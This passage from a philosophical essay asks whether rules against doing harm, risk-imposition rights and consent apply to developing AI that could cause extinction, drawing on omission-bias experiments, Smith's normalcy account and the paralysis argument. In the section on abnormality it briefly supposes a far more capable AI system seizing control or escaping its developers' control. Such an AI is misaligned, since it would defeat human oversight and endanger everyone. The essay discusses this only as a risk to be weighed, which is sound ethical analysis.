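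But Baron and Ritov also report that the reluctance fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones the flu would have killed, which suggests that participants weren't just averse to acting. Foot's verdict about the man stuck with his head inside the flooding cave follows the same pattern. People seem to care, reasonably, whether an action makes anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

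In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), Connolly and Reb disputed whether the vaccination studies had found an omission bias. Critics have objected that people find it hard to balance small probabilities, that a simple choice between vaccinating and not vaccinating would be a better test, and that inflexible beliefs influence decisions about life and death.

Simpler stories avoid some of these problems. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students a story about John, a club tennis player who is due to play the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. John knows that the house salad dressing contains a pepper Lendl is allergic to. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another Lendl orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Participants in this and similar experiments often rated the harmful omission as less immoral, although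 John's intention was the same. In the version that Baron and Ritov summarise, 10 of 33 people thought the recommendation was worse, nobody thought the silence was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference.

In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 313 Americans. This time each person read only one ending, so nobody could compare endings. Those who read about an action rated it more immoral, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in a story about a witness who either lies to the police or stays silent. They also awarded the victim more compensation, with effects of 0.53 and 0.40.

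The effect is therefore robust, but its cause is less clear. Participants also saw more intent in the actions than in the omissions, by 0.28 and 0.58 standard deviations, so some of the extra condemnation may reflect what they assumed about John's state of mind. Jamison and colleagues also found a difference in perceived causality, but they measured it by asking whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Lendl, which is closer to foresight. Cushman and Young (2011) concluded that people condemn omissions less than actions mainly because they see an omission as less of a cause.

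Spranca and colleagues think it is an error to treat the two endings differently, because what should matter is whether the outcome depended on the agent's choice, and Lendl's stomach ache depended on John's choice in both. They compare people who make this error to a student who learns to find a parallelogram's area by multiplying base by height and then does the same with a trapezoid. The rule that harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions normally works, because the actions usually do involve worse motives, more effort and better knowledge. They add that the rule is self-serving, since it excuses people from helping.

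But calling the difference a bias assumes that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight of its own. Spranca and colleagues take that assumption from philosophers such as Bennett and Peter Singer, and the ratings can't establish it. The ratings also don't quite test the asymmetry, because John, like Smith and Jones at the bathtub, has no justification whether he acts or not. A defender of the asymmetry can therefore agree with the 23 people who thought him equally bad in both cases.

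A more relevant test would give the agent a serious reason for causing harm. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* reports two experiments in which participants judged policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage to it. When they judged both options together, the total harm affected their approval, but the difference between doing and allowing did not. This poses a problem for the asymmetry, since a regulator deciding about AI also has both options to consider. But damage to a resource differs from the death of a person with a claim against being killed, and the students who compared John's recommendation with his silence also saw both endings.

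Omission bias wouldn't always favour caution about AI. Baron and Ritov report that when keeping things as they were required action, people preferred to let them change. Inaction for a company means not building, but for a government it means passing no law and letting companies carry on. The same bias could therefore lead the public to judge developers too harshly and the officials who don't regulate them too leniently.

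### Judging first and classifying afterwards

The reply to the symmetry objection first classifies building AI as doing harm and then draws a moral conclusion from that. But *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments* (Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2008) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to see behaviour as doing rather than allowing if they thought it morally bad. Someone who already considers AI companies reckless may therefore be quicker to say that the companies do harm. If they then used that classification as a reason to condemn the companies, their argument would be circular.

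Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* (2014), found a similar pattern with stories about a cart that rolls downhill and injures Tom. They varied what John does and whether he knows Tom will be hurt. In the versions where he knows, he could have avoided the harm without much sacrifice. Three experiments each had 240 participants, 30 per version. The first asked whether John did harm or allowed it, the second added "enabling harm" as an answer, and the third asked, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether he should compensate Tom.

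| What John does | "Doing", with two answers offered (knows / doesn't know) | "Enabling", with three answers offered (knows / doesn't know) | Should compensate, 1–7 (knows / doesn't know) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 83% / 57% | 13% / 53% | 6.2 / 4.9 |
| Puts down a rock that blocks Tom's escape | 60% / 40% | 53% / 77% | 6.0 / 2.6 |
| Removes a rock that would have stopped the cart | 63% / 20% | 37% / 63% | 5.9 / 2.5 |
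| Doesn't put a rock in the cart's way | 10% / 7% | 20% / 17% | 4.3 / 2.6 |

About nine in ten people said John allowed harm when he failed to stop the cart, whether or not he knew about Tom. They were more divided about removing the rock. When John knew that someone would be hurt, 63% called it doing harm, but only 20% said so of the same act when he didn't know. Barry and colleagues concede that foresight itself, rather than blame, may explain such shifts.

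They conclude that enabling is a third category, in which an agent's action matters to the harm but no complete causal process connects the two. The compensation ratings support this conclusion. Participants judged that John owes about as much for knowingly enabling the injury as for knowingly pushing the cart, but no more for innocently enabling it than for innocently failing to stop it. However, over half of the participants also chose "enabling" for the innocent push, which is doing harm on any philosopher's account. Some may have chosen it because they wanted a gentler word for an accident.

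### An ordinary case?

In a 2024 paper, Colombo takes both the intuitions and the experiments seriously by treating the distinction as a heuristic, a quick rule that usually gives good results. Suppose Alice poisons someone's drink, and the victim's bodyguard has an antidote but withholds it. Either of them could have prevented the death, but Alice's act explains it by itself, while the bodyguard's inaction explains it only together with the poisoning. Using Christopher Hitchcock's theory of causation, Colombo argues that people call behaviour "doing harm" when it departs from the normal course of events and this departure is enough to explain the harm.

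This works well in everyday life, because such departures tend to go with bad intentions, likely and serious harm, or broken social norms. Colombo expects the heuristic to be less reliable when a case is unfamiliar, leaves out important details, or involves conflicting norms.

A gamble with everyone's life has all of these features. Nobody has experience of one, the odds are deeply uncertain, and a duty not to endanger people conflicts with a duty to relieve disease. People even disagree about what the normal course of events is. If it is normal for companies to keep improving their technology, a government that halts AI development interrupts that course, and deaths from delayed cures may look like something it did. But if the normal course is that humanity goes on living, building a machine that might end it is the interruption. On Colombo's account, what counts as normal depends on both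 what people expect to happen and what they think should happen, and people disagree about both in the case of AI.

Parts of the case are more familiar. Häggström's taxi driver can see without any theory that he should ask his passengers before jumping the gap, and people have long experience of others endangering them on roads and in workplaces. Intuitions formed there are some evidence that imposing a risk requires justification, but much weaker evidence of how strong that justification must be when AI exposes eight billion people to risk and might also cure many of them.

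The arguments of Quinn, Woollard and Scheffler are less vulnerable to these experiments, because they start from general claims about owning a body or holding people responsible and use paired cases mainly as illustrations. Colombo's theory threatens them more than the framing results do, because it denies that the distinction has moral weight of its own. If doing harm matters only as a sign of intention, likelihood, severity or a broken norm, a regulator who can examine those directly has no reason to judge a harm more strictly because it was done rather than allowed. Developers don't intend a catastrophe, so the case for a strict limit would then depend on how likely and severe the harm is, and on whether there is a sound norm against exposing people to it without their agreement.

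## Does the rule against doing harm cover risks, and where does it stop?

Suppose someone puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man's head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the man never learns what happened. He has suffered no harm, so a rule that forbids only doing harm does not forbid this. Yet a witness could justifiably have used force to stop it, a court could punish it, and no amount of amusement would have justified it. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, takes these as signs that the gunman infringed one of the sleeper's rights. The natural candidate is a right that others not expose him to a risk of harm.

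The case for a strict AI limit depends on a right of this kind, because many of the releases the limit would forbid might well have caused no disaster. But almost everything people do puts someone else at some risk. In Smith's example, making toast could start a fire that kills the neighbour, though the chance is perhaps one in billions. If the right covers every risk, however small, nobody may make toast, drive a car or cook for friends. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

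"Risk" here has to mean risk on the evidence people have when they act. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found this very unlikely, although their report called for further work. As Häggström points out, we now know it couldn't have happened, but the people in charge didn't. If only the physical facts mattered, the test would have put nobody at risk from this, and its organisers would have had no reason to check.

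### Thresholds

The obvious fix is to give people a right only against risks above some threshold. The risk from making toast would fall below it, and the risk from Russian roulette above it. Many industries already use limits like this.

Smith describes two problems with using a threshold. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000, and the gunman first picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The sleeper's chance of dying is now one in 600,000, which is below the threshold. The gunman is still not allowed to pull the trigger for fun, and a witness is allowed to stop him.

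The second problem comes from a case of David McCarthy's, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into the pond he shares with his neighbour, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming her. If he tips it into a river, it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of the million people downstream. If the threshold for infringing a right lies between those two figures, only dumping it in the pond would infringe anyone's right, so the river looks like the better choice. But if the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

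The risk of extinction from AI is spread over even more people, but their individual risks are not independent, since either nearly everyone dies or nobody does. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A threshold on each person's risk would therefore treat it the same whether it threatened eight people or eight billion. The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue against this with a simple case in *The Paralysis Argument*. You are about to press a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people. Clearly, they write, "you need to think again". So if there is a threshold, it has to fall as the number of possible victims rises.

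The levels of risk that worry Häggström and Aaronson would exceed any sensible threshold. A 2% chance of extinction, for example, is ten thousand times Smith's illustrative threshold. But a developer who puts the chance at one in ten million can say that the right doesn't apply, and under deep uncertainty nobody can prove the developer wrong. A threshold therefore settles whether the right applies only for people who already roughly agree on how dangerous AI is.

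### Rights that can give way

McCarthy abandons thresholds and holds that every risk infringes a right, but that people may infringe a right when they have strong enough reasons. For example, a man who falls ill and can save himself only by taking a stranger's medicine without asking infringes the stranger's right but does nothing wrong. This view also ranks the pond and the river correctly, because using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes one. Some versions add that anyone who imposes a risk owes compensation to the people it harms.

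In a 2016 article on the problem of paralysis, Sune Holm criticised both the threshold and the right that can be outweighed. A common objection to the second is that it makes rights weak. The only reason for making toast is that someone would rather have it than bread, and if this outweighs the neighbours' right, that right can't matter much.

McCarthy also needs to explain why making toast is acceptable but playing Russian roulette with 100,000 revolvers is not. He answers that the gunman intends to impose a risk, whereas the person making toast only foresees one. Holm's suggestion, as Smith reports it, is similar: the risk to the sleeper is among the gunman's reasons for acting. In reply, Smith imagines a man whose toaster is broken. Someone offers to make him a slice if he will play the low-risk version of roulette on the sleeper. The man wants only the toast, but if he agrees, he behaves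 hardly any better than the original gunman. Conversely, a man who switches on his toaster purely in the hope of burning down his neighbour's house has a nasty motive, but it would still be wrong for the neighbour to break his fingers to stop him.

Smith's broken toaster example suggests that AI developers can't defend imposing a risk of catastrophe by saying they don't want one. If intention made the difference, that defence would put them in the same moral category as people making toast. But a person who is willing to gamble with someone's life for the sake of something else wrongs that person even if he regrets the danger.

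On McCarthy's view, the rule against doing harm covers every risk, including catastrophic AI risk. Whether developers may impose that risk then depends on how strong their reasons are, and curing most causes of death is a much better reason than a convenience such as making toast. Judging those reasons again means weighing benefits against harms, with extra weight on the harms. Promising compensation adds little if the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. A company could pay everyone in advance, but people who never agreed to sell their safety could still object.

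Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), proposes a different exception. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Motorists endanger one another, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Neighbours likewise accept the tiny danger from each other's toasters. The sleeper, however, gains nothing from a practice that lets people play Russian roulette on him, however many revolvers they use.

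AI development does not fit this exception well. A handful of companies expose everyone to the risk, and hardly anyone else could expose those companies to anything similar. A defender of the companies can reply that a fair exchange may include benefits as well as risks, and that everyone would gain from better medicine. But Hansson's condition has to hold for each person. A healthy twenty-year-old who would do better to wait ten years for a safer system could say that the present arrangement is to other people's advantage but not hers. So on Hansson's account too, the rule covers catastrophic AI risk, at least until someone can show that the exchange is fair to people like her.

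### When permitted acts add up

A threshold can also permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. You may do so if he means to kill them, but not if he is innocent, and you can't be sure which he is. Suppose the rule lets you shoot when the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and your evidence puts it at 4%. Now suppose there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten. The rule lets you shoot each skier, considered separately. But if the probabilities are independent, the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the rule forbids shooting both.

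Michael Huemer makes a related argument in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) against any theory that gives some reasons absolute priority over others. If the priority holds only when a violation is certain, the theory is irrelevant in practice. If it holds for even the slightest chance of one, the theory is absurdly demanding. If it holds only above some probability in between, the theory sometimes permits each of two acts but forbids doing both.

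In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch argued that deontologists consider people one at a time. Each skier has his own claim against being shot, and there is no reason to combine one man's chance of being innocent with the other's. This is a good answer for the skiers, but it doesn't help with AI, because successive releases expose the same people, and each of them can complain about the total risk.

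Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's Faust parameter of 2% to each release separately, because the risk accumulates. If each release independently carried a 2% risk, the total risk would pass one half by the 35th release.

The calculation doesn't require the releases to be independent. They may all rely on the same safety method, and if that method works, perhaps none of them is dangerous. But if the risk at each release is still 2%, given everything learnt from earlier models and the fact that humanity has survived them, the chances of survival multiply in the same way. The total risk is lower only if the risk per release falls as experience builds up, and a fixed limit for each release doesn't make it fall.

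To keep the total risk from 35 equally risky releases at 2%, regulators would have to hold each one to about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700. They would also have to divide the 2% among companies, because if five companies each kept their own total to 2%, and the risks were independent, together they would impose a risk of nearly 10%.

A limit on total risk requires a way to decide which acts to count together. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adopts Lazar and Lee-Stronach's test, which groups acts under the narrowest description that still carries the same type of risk. Lighting different rings on a gas hob counts as the same type of behaviour because each risks a gas explosion. By this test, a regulator should probably add up the risks from releases of ever more capable general-purpose models, whichever company makes them. A chess program would not count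 towards the total, because it could not possibly take over the world.

A harm multiplier avoids the skiers' paradox because it has no cut-off level of risk. If the expected deaths averted (B) exceed k times the expected deaths caused (H) for each of two releases, then adding the two gives

B₁ + B₂ > k × (H₁ + H₂),

and so the multiplier permits the pair as well. The one thing to watch is double counting. If two models would deliver the same cure, the second can claim only the lives it saves beyond those the first would have saved.

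### Would a catastrophe need explaining?

Thresholds and multipliers both need a probability, and people can't agree on one for AI. Martin Smith's own proposal doesn't need one. He distinguishes the usual idea of risk, which depends on how probable an outcome is, from another, which depends on how abnormal it would be. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself.

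If a toaster starts a fire that kills the neighbour, people want to know how it happened. There must have been a faulty wire or something flammable nearby, and the owner must have failed to put the fire out or raise the alarm. If the gunman shoots the sleeper dead, nobody needs such an explanation, however many revolvers he chose from, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Smith compares this to a lottery, in which any particular set of winning numbers is very improbable but needs no more explanation than any other.

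To make this more precise, he ranks possible situations by how normal they are. If people come to harm in some of the most normal situations in which an act takes place, the harm has an abnormality of zero and the risk is at its highest. If harm occurs only in less normal situations, its abnormality is higher and the risk is lower. He holds that people have a right against any act for which the abnormality of harming them is below some threshold. Russian roulette always infringes this right, and making toast doesn't.

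Suppose an AI system far more capable than humans seizes control. If its developers had trained it by methods that nobody had shown to work on such powerful systems, and couldn't tell what goals it had acquired, the disaster would be easy to explain. Given the AI Security Institute's doubts about present safety methods, Smith's account provides a good case for applying the rule against doing harm to the risk of building such systems. The rule might not cover that risk if the system would have to defeat several well-tested safeguards, each of which normally holds. This makes Häggström's burden of proof more definite. Developers would have to show that a catastrophe could come about only through failures that would themselves need explaining, rather than that its probability was below some number.

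People would still disagree. A developer who thinks training reliably produces the goals its designers want would find a takeover astonishing, while a pessimist would find it natural. But they could argue about particular safeguards and how those might fail, which is easier to make progress on than whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 20%.

The proposal has consequences that many people will find hard to believe when a risk falls on a large population. Smith imagines that a high fence and trespass laws keep people away from the poisoned river, so that any poisoning would call for a special explanation. Even if so many people live downstream that somebody will probably climb the fence and be harmed, the man may infringe nobody's right by using the river, and Smith accepts that using it could be better than using the pond.

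Abnormality also doesn't accumulate. Smith shows that if it would be fairly normal for someone in a group to come to harm, it must be just as normal for some particular member to come to harm. So dividing a risk among many people can make it disappear under a probability threshold, but not on his account. Likewise, if a catastrophe would be highly abnormal for each of a thousand model releases, it would also be highly abnormal for the thousand together. That avoids the skiers' paradox but ignores the accumulation that Häggström warns about. Smith notes that one could accept both a right against probable harm and a right against normal harm. For AI, this seems wiser than relying on either alone, though we would then still need probabilities where a catastrophe would be abnormal.

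Smith tentatively suggests that normalcy matters morally because a person who sets off a chain of events isn't fully responsible for harm that comes about only through outside factors, such as a gas leak. The gunman, by contrast, would be fully responsible for the sleeper's death, however lucky he had expected to be.

### The paralysis argument

People can foresee all these risks. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the unforeseeable effects of ordinary acts pose a much worse problem for anyone who accepts the asymmetry. Their argument has five premises.

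The first is that ordinary acts have enormous unforeseeable consequences. If you drive to the supermarket, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. You are then part of the cause of everything that person and their descendants do. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal one. Over the generations, your trip will probably kill people who would otherwise have lived and save about as many others.

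The second premise is the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm. If you drive, you do the harm that follows from your trip, while if you sit still at home, you only allow whatever harm occurs instead.

The third is that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to do an equal amount of good. MacAskill and Mogensen need this because the trip also saves lives. They think defenders of the asymmetry need it too. Rescuers who run over a trapped man to reach five others kill him but also actively save the five, so the difference between killing and letting die doesn't explain why saving the five fails to justify killing him.

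The fourth is that doing good has no similar priority over letting good happen. Suppose you can use the last vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for somebody else who will use it to save five. You should leave it. If saving people yourself carried as much extra weight as killing them yourself does, you would have to use the vial.

The fifth concerns uncertainty. When people don't know what an act will lead to, they should first rank the possible outcomes, counting harm done more heavily than harm allowed, and then weight each outcome by its probability.

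Together, these points imply that people should do as little as possible. Suppose that a trip to the supermarket will eventually cause N deaths and prevent N others. If each death caused counts k times as much as each death prevented, the balance is N − kN, which is negative whenever k is greater than 1 and gets worse as N grows. The benefit of having groceries is too small to make up for this, and the same goes for nearly everything anyone does. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the conclusion with the ideal death in Jain ethics, which is to sit still until one starves so as to harm no living thing. They think the conclusion is absurd and blame the usual distinctions between doing and allowing harm, and between harming and benefiting.

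MacAskill and Mogensen argue that even a chain of causes this long and tangled can amount to doing harm. They imagine a stage magician's box that contains millions of mechanisms nobody understands. If you press the button on top, the person in the middle of the front row will die. You would be that person's killer even if you didn't know how the box works. The example also counts against the view that developers can't do harm through a neural network whose workings they don't understand.

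An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and Altruistic Longtermism*, makes the more promising objection that the argument works only if the extra weight on harm is large enough to outweigh all the good that results, which MacAskill and Mogensen don't show. If the lives that follow from a car trip contain far more good than harm, a modest extra weight on harm would still permit the trip. The post compares driving to having a child, which also leads to countless unforeseeable harms and benefits. Most deontologists think people may have children, so presumably they don't put enough weight on harm to forbid driving either.

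MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution permits people to act as long as they devote themselves to improving the very long-term future. That would be extremely demanding, and many deontologists reject consequentialism partly because they find it too demanding. According to the post, the solution probably wouldn't work anyway, since anyone who makes a long human future more likely also causes a vast number of harms.

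### Who is more at risk than before?

Unruh defends the asymmetry against the paralysis argument, but she rejects two easy defenses. The first is that distant harms are too remote to count. She argues that the rule against doing harm gives you a reason not to tip an unknown chemical into a well, even if all you know is that it will turn poisonous one day and you can't say who will die or when. The second is that people need freedom to live their lives. Drawing on Woollard's account of imposition, she argues that people may cook and drive despite the danger, because a ban on every small risk would take away their authority over their own bodies and belongings. But this can justify only small risks, and the paralysis argument concerns deaths that are almost certain.

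Her solution depends on what an act does to people's prospects. Suppose Ann endangers drivers by placing a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, from which it will probably fall. In another version, a rock is already on the rail, and Ann swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will fall at a different moment and may hit a different car. If it kills someone, Ann will have caused that death, but she didn't increase any driver's chance of being hit.

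Unruh thinks ordinary acts are like swapping the rock. For any person living 200 years from now, your trip to the supermarket is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. Because the trip doesn't raise anyone's risk ex ante, she thinks the reason against it is much weaker than the reason against ordinary cases of doing harm, and too weak to require you to stay at home. Knowing that somebody will be worse off ex post may call for precautions or compensation, but in her view it doesn't make the act wrong.

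MacAskill and Mogensen anticipated a reply along these lines. They borrow a case from Kamm, in which a town considers buying a computer-controlled ambulance. When the ambulance is rushing patients to hospital, the computer keeps it from stopping for a pedestrian if stopping would lead to more deaths than it prevents. Everyone in town is more likely to survive with the ambulance than without it, yet buying it seems wrong. So an act can break the rule against doing harm even if it improves everyone's prospects.

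Unruh agrees that the town shouldn't buy it, but argues that this is because the rule applies to each kind of harm separately. A company whose product increases the risk of one cancer and reduces the risk of another by the same amount has still given people a reason to object. Similarly, the ambulance makes residents more likely to be run over, even though it makes them less likely to die for lack of treatment. The town could buy an ordinary ambulance that sometimes causes accidents if it also trained the drivers well enough to keep the risk of such accidents from rising.

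Developing a far more capable AI system differs from swapping the rock because it exposes everyone to a risk of being killed by the system, which nobody faced before it existed. The system might also cure diseases and so lower everyone's overall chance of dying early. On Unruh's account, the rule against doing harm would still cover the risk, just as it covers the ambulance's risk despite the lives the ambulance saves. So even if Bostrom is right about life expectancy, developers would need a stronger justification than a net saving of lives.

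A critic can ask why the cause of death should matter so much. If the relevant harm is dying early, an AI system that lowers everyone's chance of dying early raises nobody's risk, and only people whose prospects get worse have a complaint. Unruh's verdict on AI therefore depends on how finely we distinguish harms. The ambulance case is some evidence for distinguishing them by cause, but it is a single intuition about an unusual case, and the framing experiments are a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

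Her account does explain why the unforeseeable effects of building or halting AI give no reason to prefer either course. Both would change who meets whom and who is born, and both would lead to deaths that nobody can now foresee. For any particular future person, these effects are as likely to help as to harm. Foreseeable dangers, including the danger that a powerful system escapes control, do not cancel out in this way.

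Some companies might claim that their releases are like swapping the rock, because a rival would soon release something equally dangerous. Unruh accepts that harming people is easier to justify if they would have suffered the same harm anyway. But Ann takes the old rock away when she puts down the new one, whereas a company that releases a model usually leaves its rivals' models in place. Even if a rival would soon have released a similar model, the company that releases first may increase the danger by making the others hurry. And a government with the power to restrain all the companies at once can't appeal to what a rival would release, unless that rival is in a country beyond its reach.

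## Have the people exposed consented, and does it matter?

Bostrom's heart patient may be wise to choose bypass surgery, but her surgeon must not operate without her consent, however good the odds. Much of the reply to the symmetry objection depends on her right to decide, which Quinn thought was part of what makes a person's body their own. A developer who raises everyone's chance of dying through a project that might also cure them resembles a surgeon who operates without consent.

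The taxi driver in Häggström's story is reckless, but he asks his passengers before jumping the gap. If they all agree, the jump is still foolish, but none of them can complain that he risked their lives without permission. Suppose instead that one passenger is dying and needs the hospital across the canal, so she agrees, but the other two refuse. Her consent removes her own complaint but not theirs, so the driver should let them out before he jumps. With AI, nobody can opt out, so people who want to take the gamble can't do so without imposing it on everyone else.

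Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. In the comments on the paper's online version, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that Bostrom's surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and has a utilitarian planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that someone can still work out the odds to help her choose. He added that one can also work out the odds for AI without settling who ought to decide.

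That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But it means no one can treat the result as permission to launch, just as a surgeon can't treat survival statistics as permission to operate.

### A veto for everyone

The obvious way to apply medical consent to AI is to ask everybody and go ahead only if they all agree. Häggström draws on a 2006 article by Hansson to explain the problem with this. If every person affected by a large engineering project could veto it, none would go ahead, and the technological progress that made people rich would stop. Without a veto, in Hansson's view, the arrangement shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

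Medicine mostly avoids this dilemma because one patient can refuse an operation without preventing others from having it. People can't individually opt out of the risks from a dam, a power station or a machine that might take over the world. Häggström accepts that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit such cases, and he admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence.

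Using a chatbot every day does not signal consent to the risk of an AI catastrophe, though a company might take a user's acceptance of its terms of service as acceptance of AI development as a whole. Using a product can signal consent to a risk only if people can avoid the risk by not using it, and giving up the chatbot would hardly change a user's chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

### Majority approval

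Häggström proposes collective consent instead. In 2025 he called for democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand the subject, and he noted that nothing like this existed. In 2026 he asked for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. One of his reasons is the risk of extinction. He also expects the technology to cause havoc in the labour market and transform the rest of society even if it works as intended, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without their approval.

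A majority's approval isn't the consent of the minority. If two of the three passengers vote to jump, the third still hasn't agreed to it. A vote can still be a fair way to settle a question when everyone must live with the same answer. People who lose a vote on a dam had an equal say, and they can campaign to reverse the decision later. But nobody can reverse an extinction, which is a good reason to ask for more than a bare majority when a decision risks one.

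Voters would also need to know what they were voting on. They could consent despite deep uncertainty, just as a patient can consent to an experimental operation if the surgeon admits that nobody knows the odds. But the surgeon must also disclose the test results, and AI companies, which hold much of the relevant evidence, would likewise have to disclose it.

Opinion polls give some idea of how such a vote might go in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC research centre in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI in the country was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% said its development was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow". About eight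 in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

The wording of such questions affects the answers, so *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that worded the question differently. All five used random samples, and all found more negative views than positive ones.

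The Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. A Quinnipiac poll without such a popular middle option found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. So offering a middle answer sharply reduces the share of positive answers but doesn't change which side is larger.

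Only one of the questions Roser reports is about extinction. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concludes that 73% believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That seems a reasonable reading, but people can be concerned about a risk and still think it worth taking, as most surgical patients do.

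None of these questions is about the bargain Bostrom describes, in which people accept some chance that everyone dies in return for some chance of a cure for most diseases. The polls are good evidence that Americans have not given their approval, but weaker evidence of whether they would accept that bargain. Americans also can't answer for everyone else. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of 37 countries polled by Gallup, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. A world referendum might therefore go differently from an American one, though positive feelings about today's AI aren't consent to a risk of extinction.

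Some campaigners want to make public approval a formal condition for developing superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in 2025, calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. The institute complained in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent". *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo.

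The statement doesn't specify which public must agree, or by how large a margin. It requires public approval to end the ban but not to keep it, so the ban stays if the public is evenly split. The rule therefore treats imposed risk more strictly than forgone benefits. Supporters can say that a family evenly divided over whether to jump the bridge shouldn't jump it, while a critic will ask why the passenger who needs a hospital should have to win the vote.

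### What people would agree to

If an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman who will die within the hour without surgery, the surgeon operates without asking because she would almost certainly agree if she could. Perhaps hypothetical consent is also sufficient to justify imposing AI risk, provided the gamble is good enough that everyone would accept it if they thought clearly.

Hypothetical consent is more useful for people who can't answer, such as small children, than for most adults, who can. A surgeon who guesses what a conscious patient would say, instead of asking her, treats her badly even when he guesses right. It is hard to see why a company may rely on hypothetical consent for adults merely because asking them is expensive and they might refuse.

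We also can't easily guess what people would say. Bostrom's calculations concern how long and how well people can expect to live. He notes that people's stated preferences may not match these interests, because people may disagree about the facts, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misjudge what is good for them. Kulveit gives examples of what the calculations leave out, such as wanting the world not to end and wanting to live in a world one understands. Another commenter pointed out that many people, religious or not, regard the pursuit of immortality as hubris and would find a world of ageless people repellent. The offer of a thousand extra years may do little to persuade them to accept the risk.

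Even people who want long lives may not want to gamble for them. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once, even with a $10,000 bonus. He builds this reluctance into his later models. Häggström suspects that most ordinary people would answer with an obscenity if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000.

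One could reply that these people are confused about their own preferences, but Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't object to all paternalism, only to the kind that would accept a 95% chance of killing everyone in order to give people very long lives. The reply also undermines the appeal to consent, because if someone may correct people's stated preferences until they favour the gamble, its justification is the corrector's opinion of their interests rather than their agreement.

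### Better prospects for each person

Another approach is to set consent aside and ask whether developers could justify the risk to each person separately. This idea underlies contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles permitting it. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them up, so a million headaches can't outweigh a death.

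Risk is a problem for contractualists. If they judge a policy ex post, anyone it kills has a very strong complaint, so almost any activity that will eventually kill somebody looks unjustifiable. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that they should judge policies ex ante instead.

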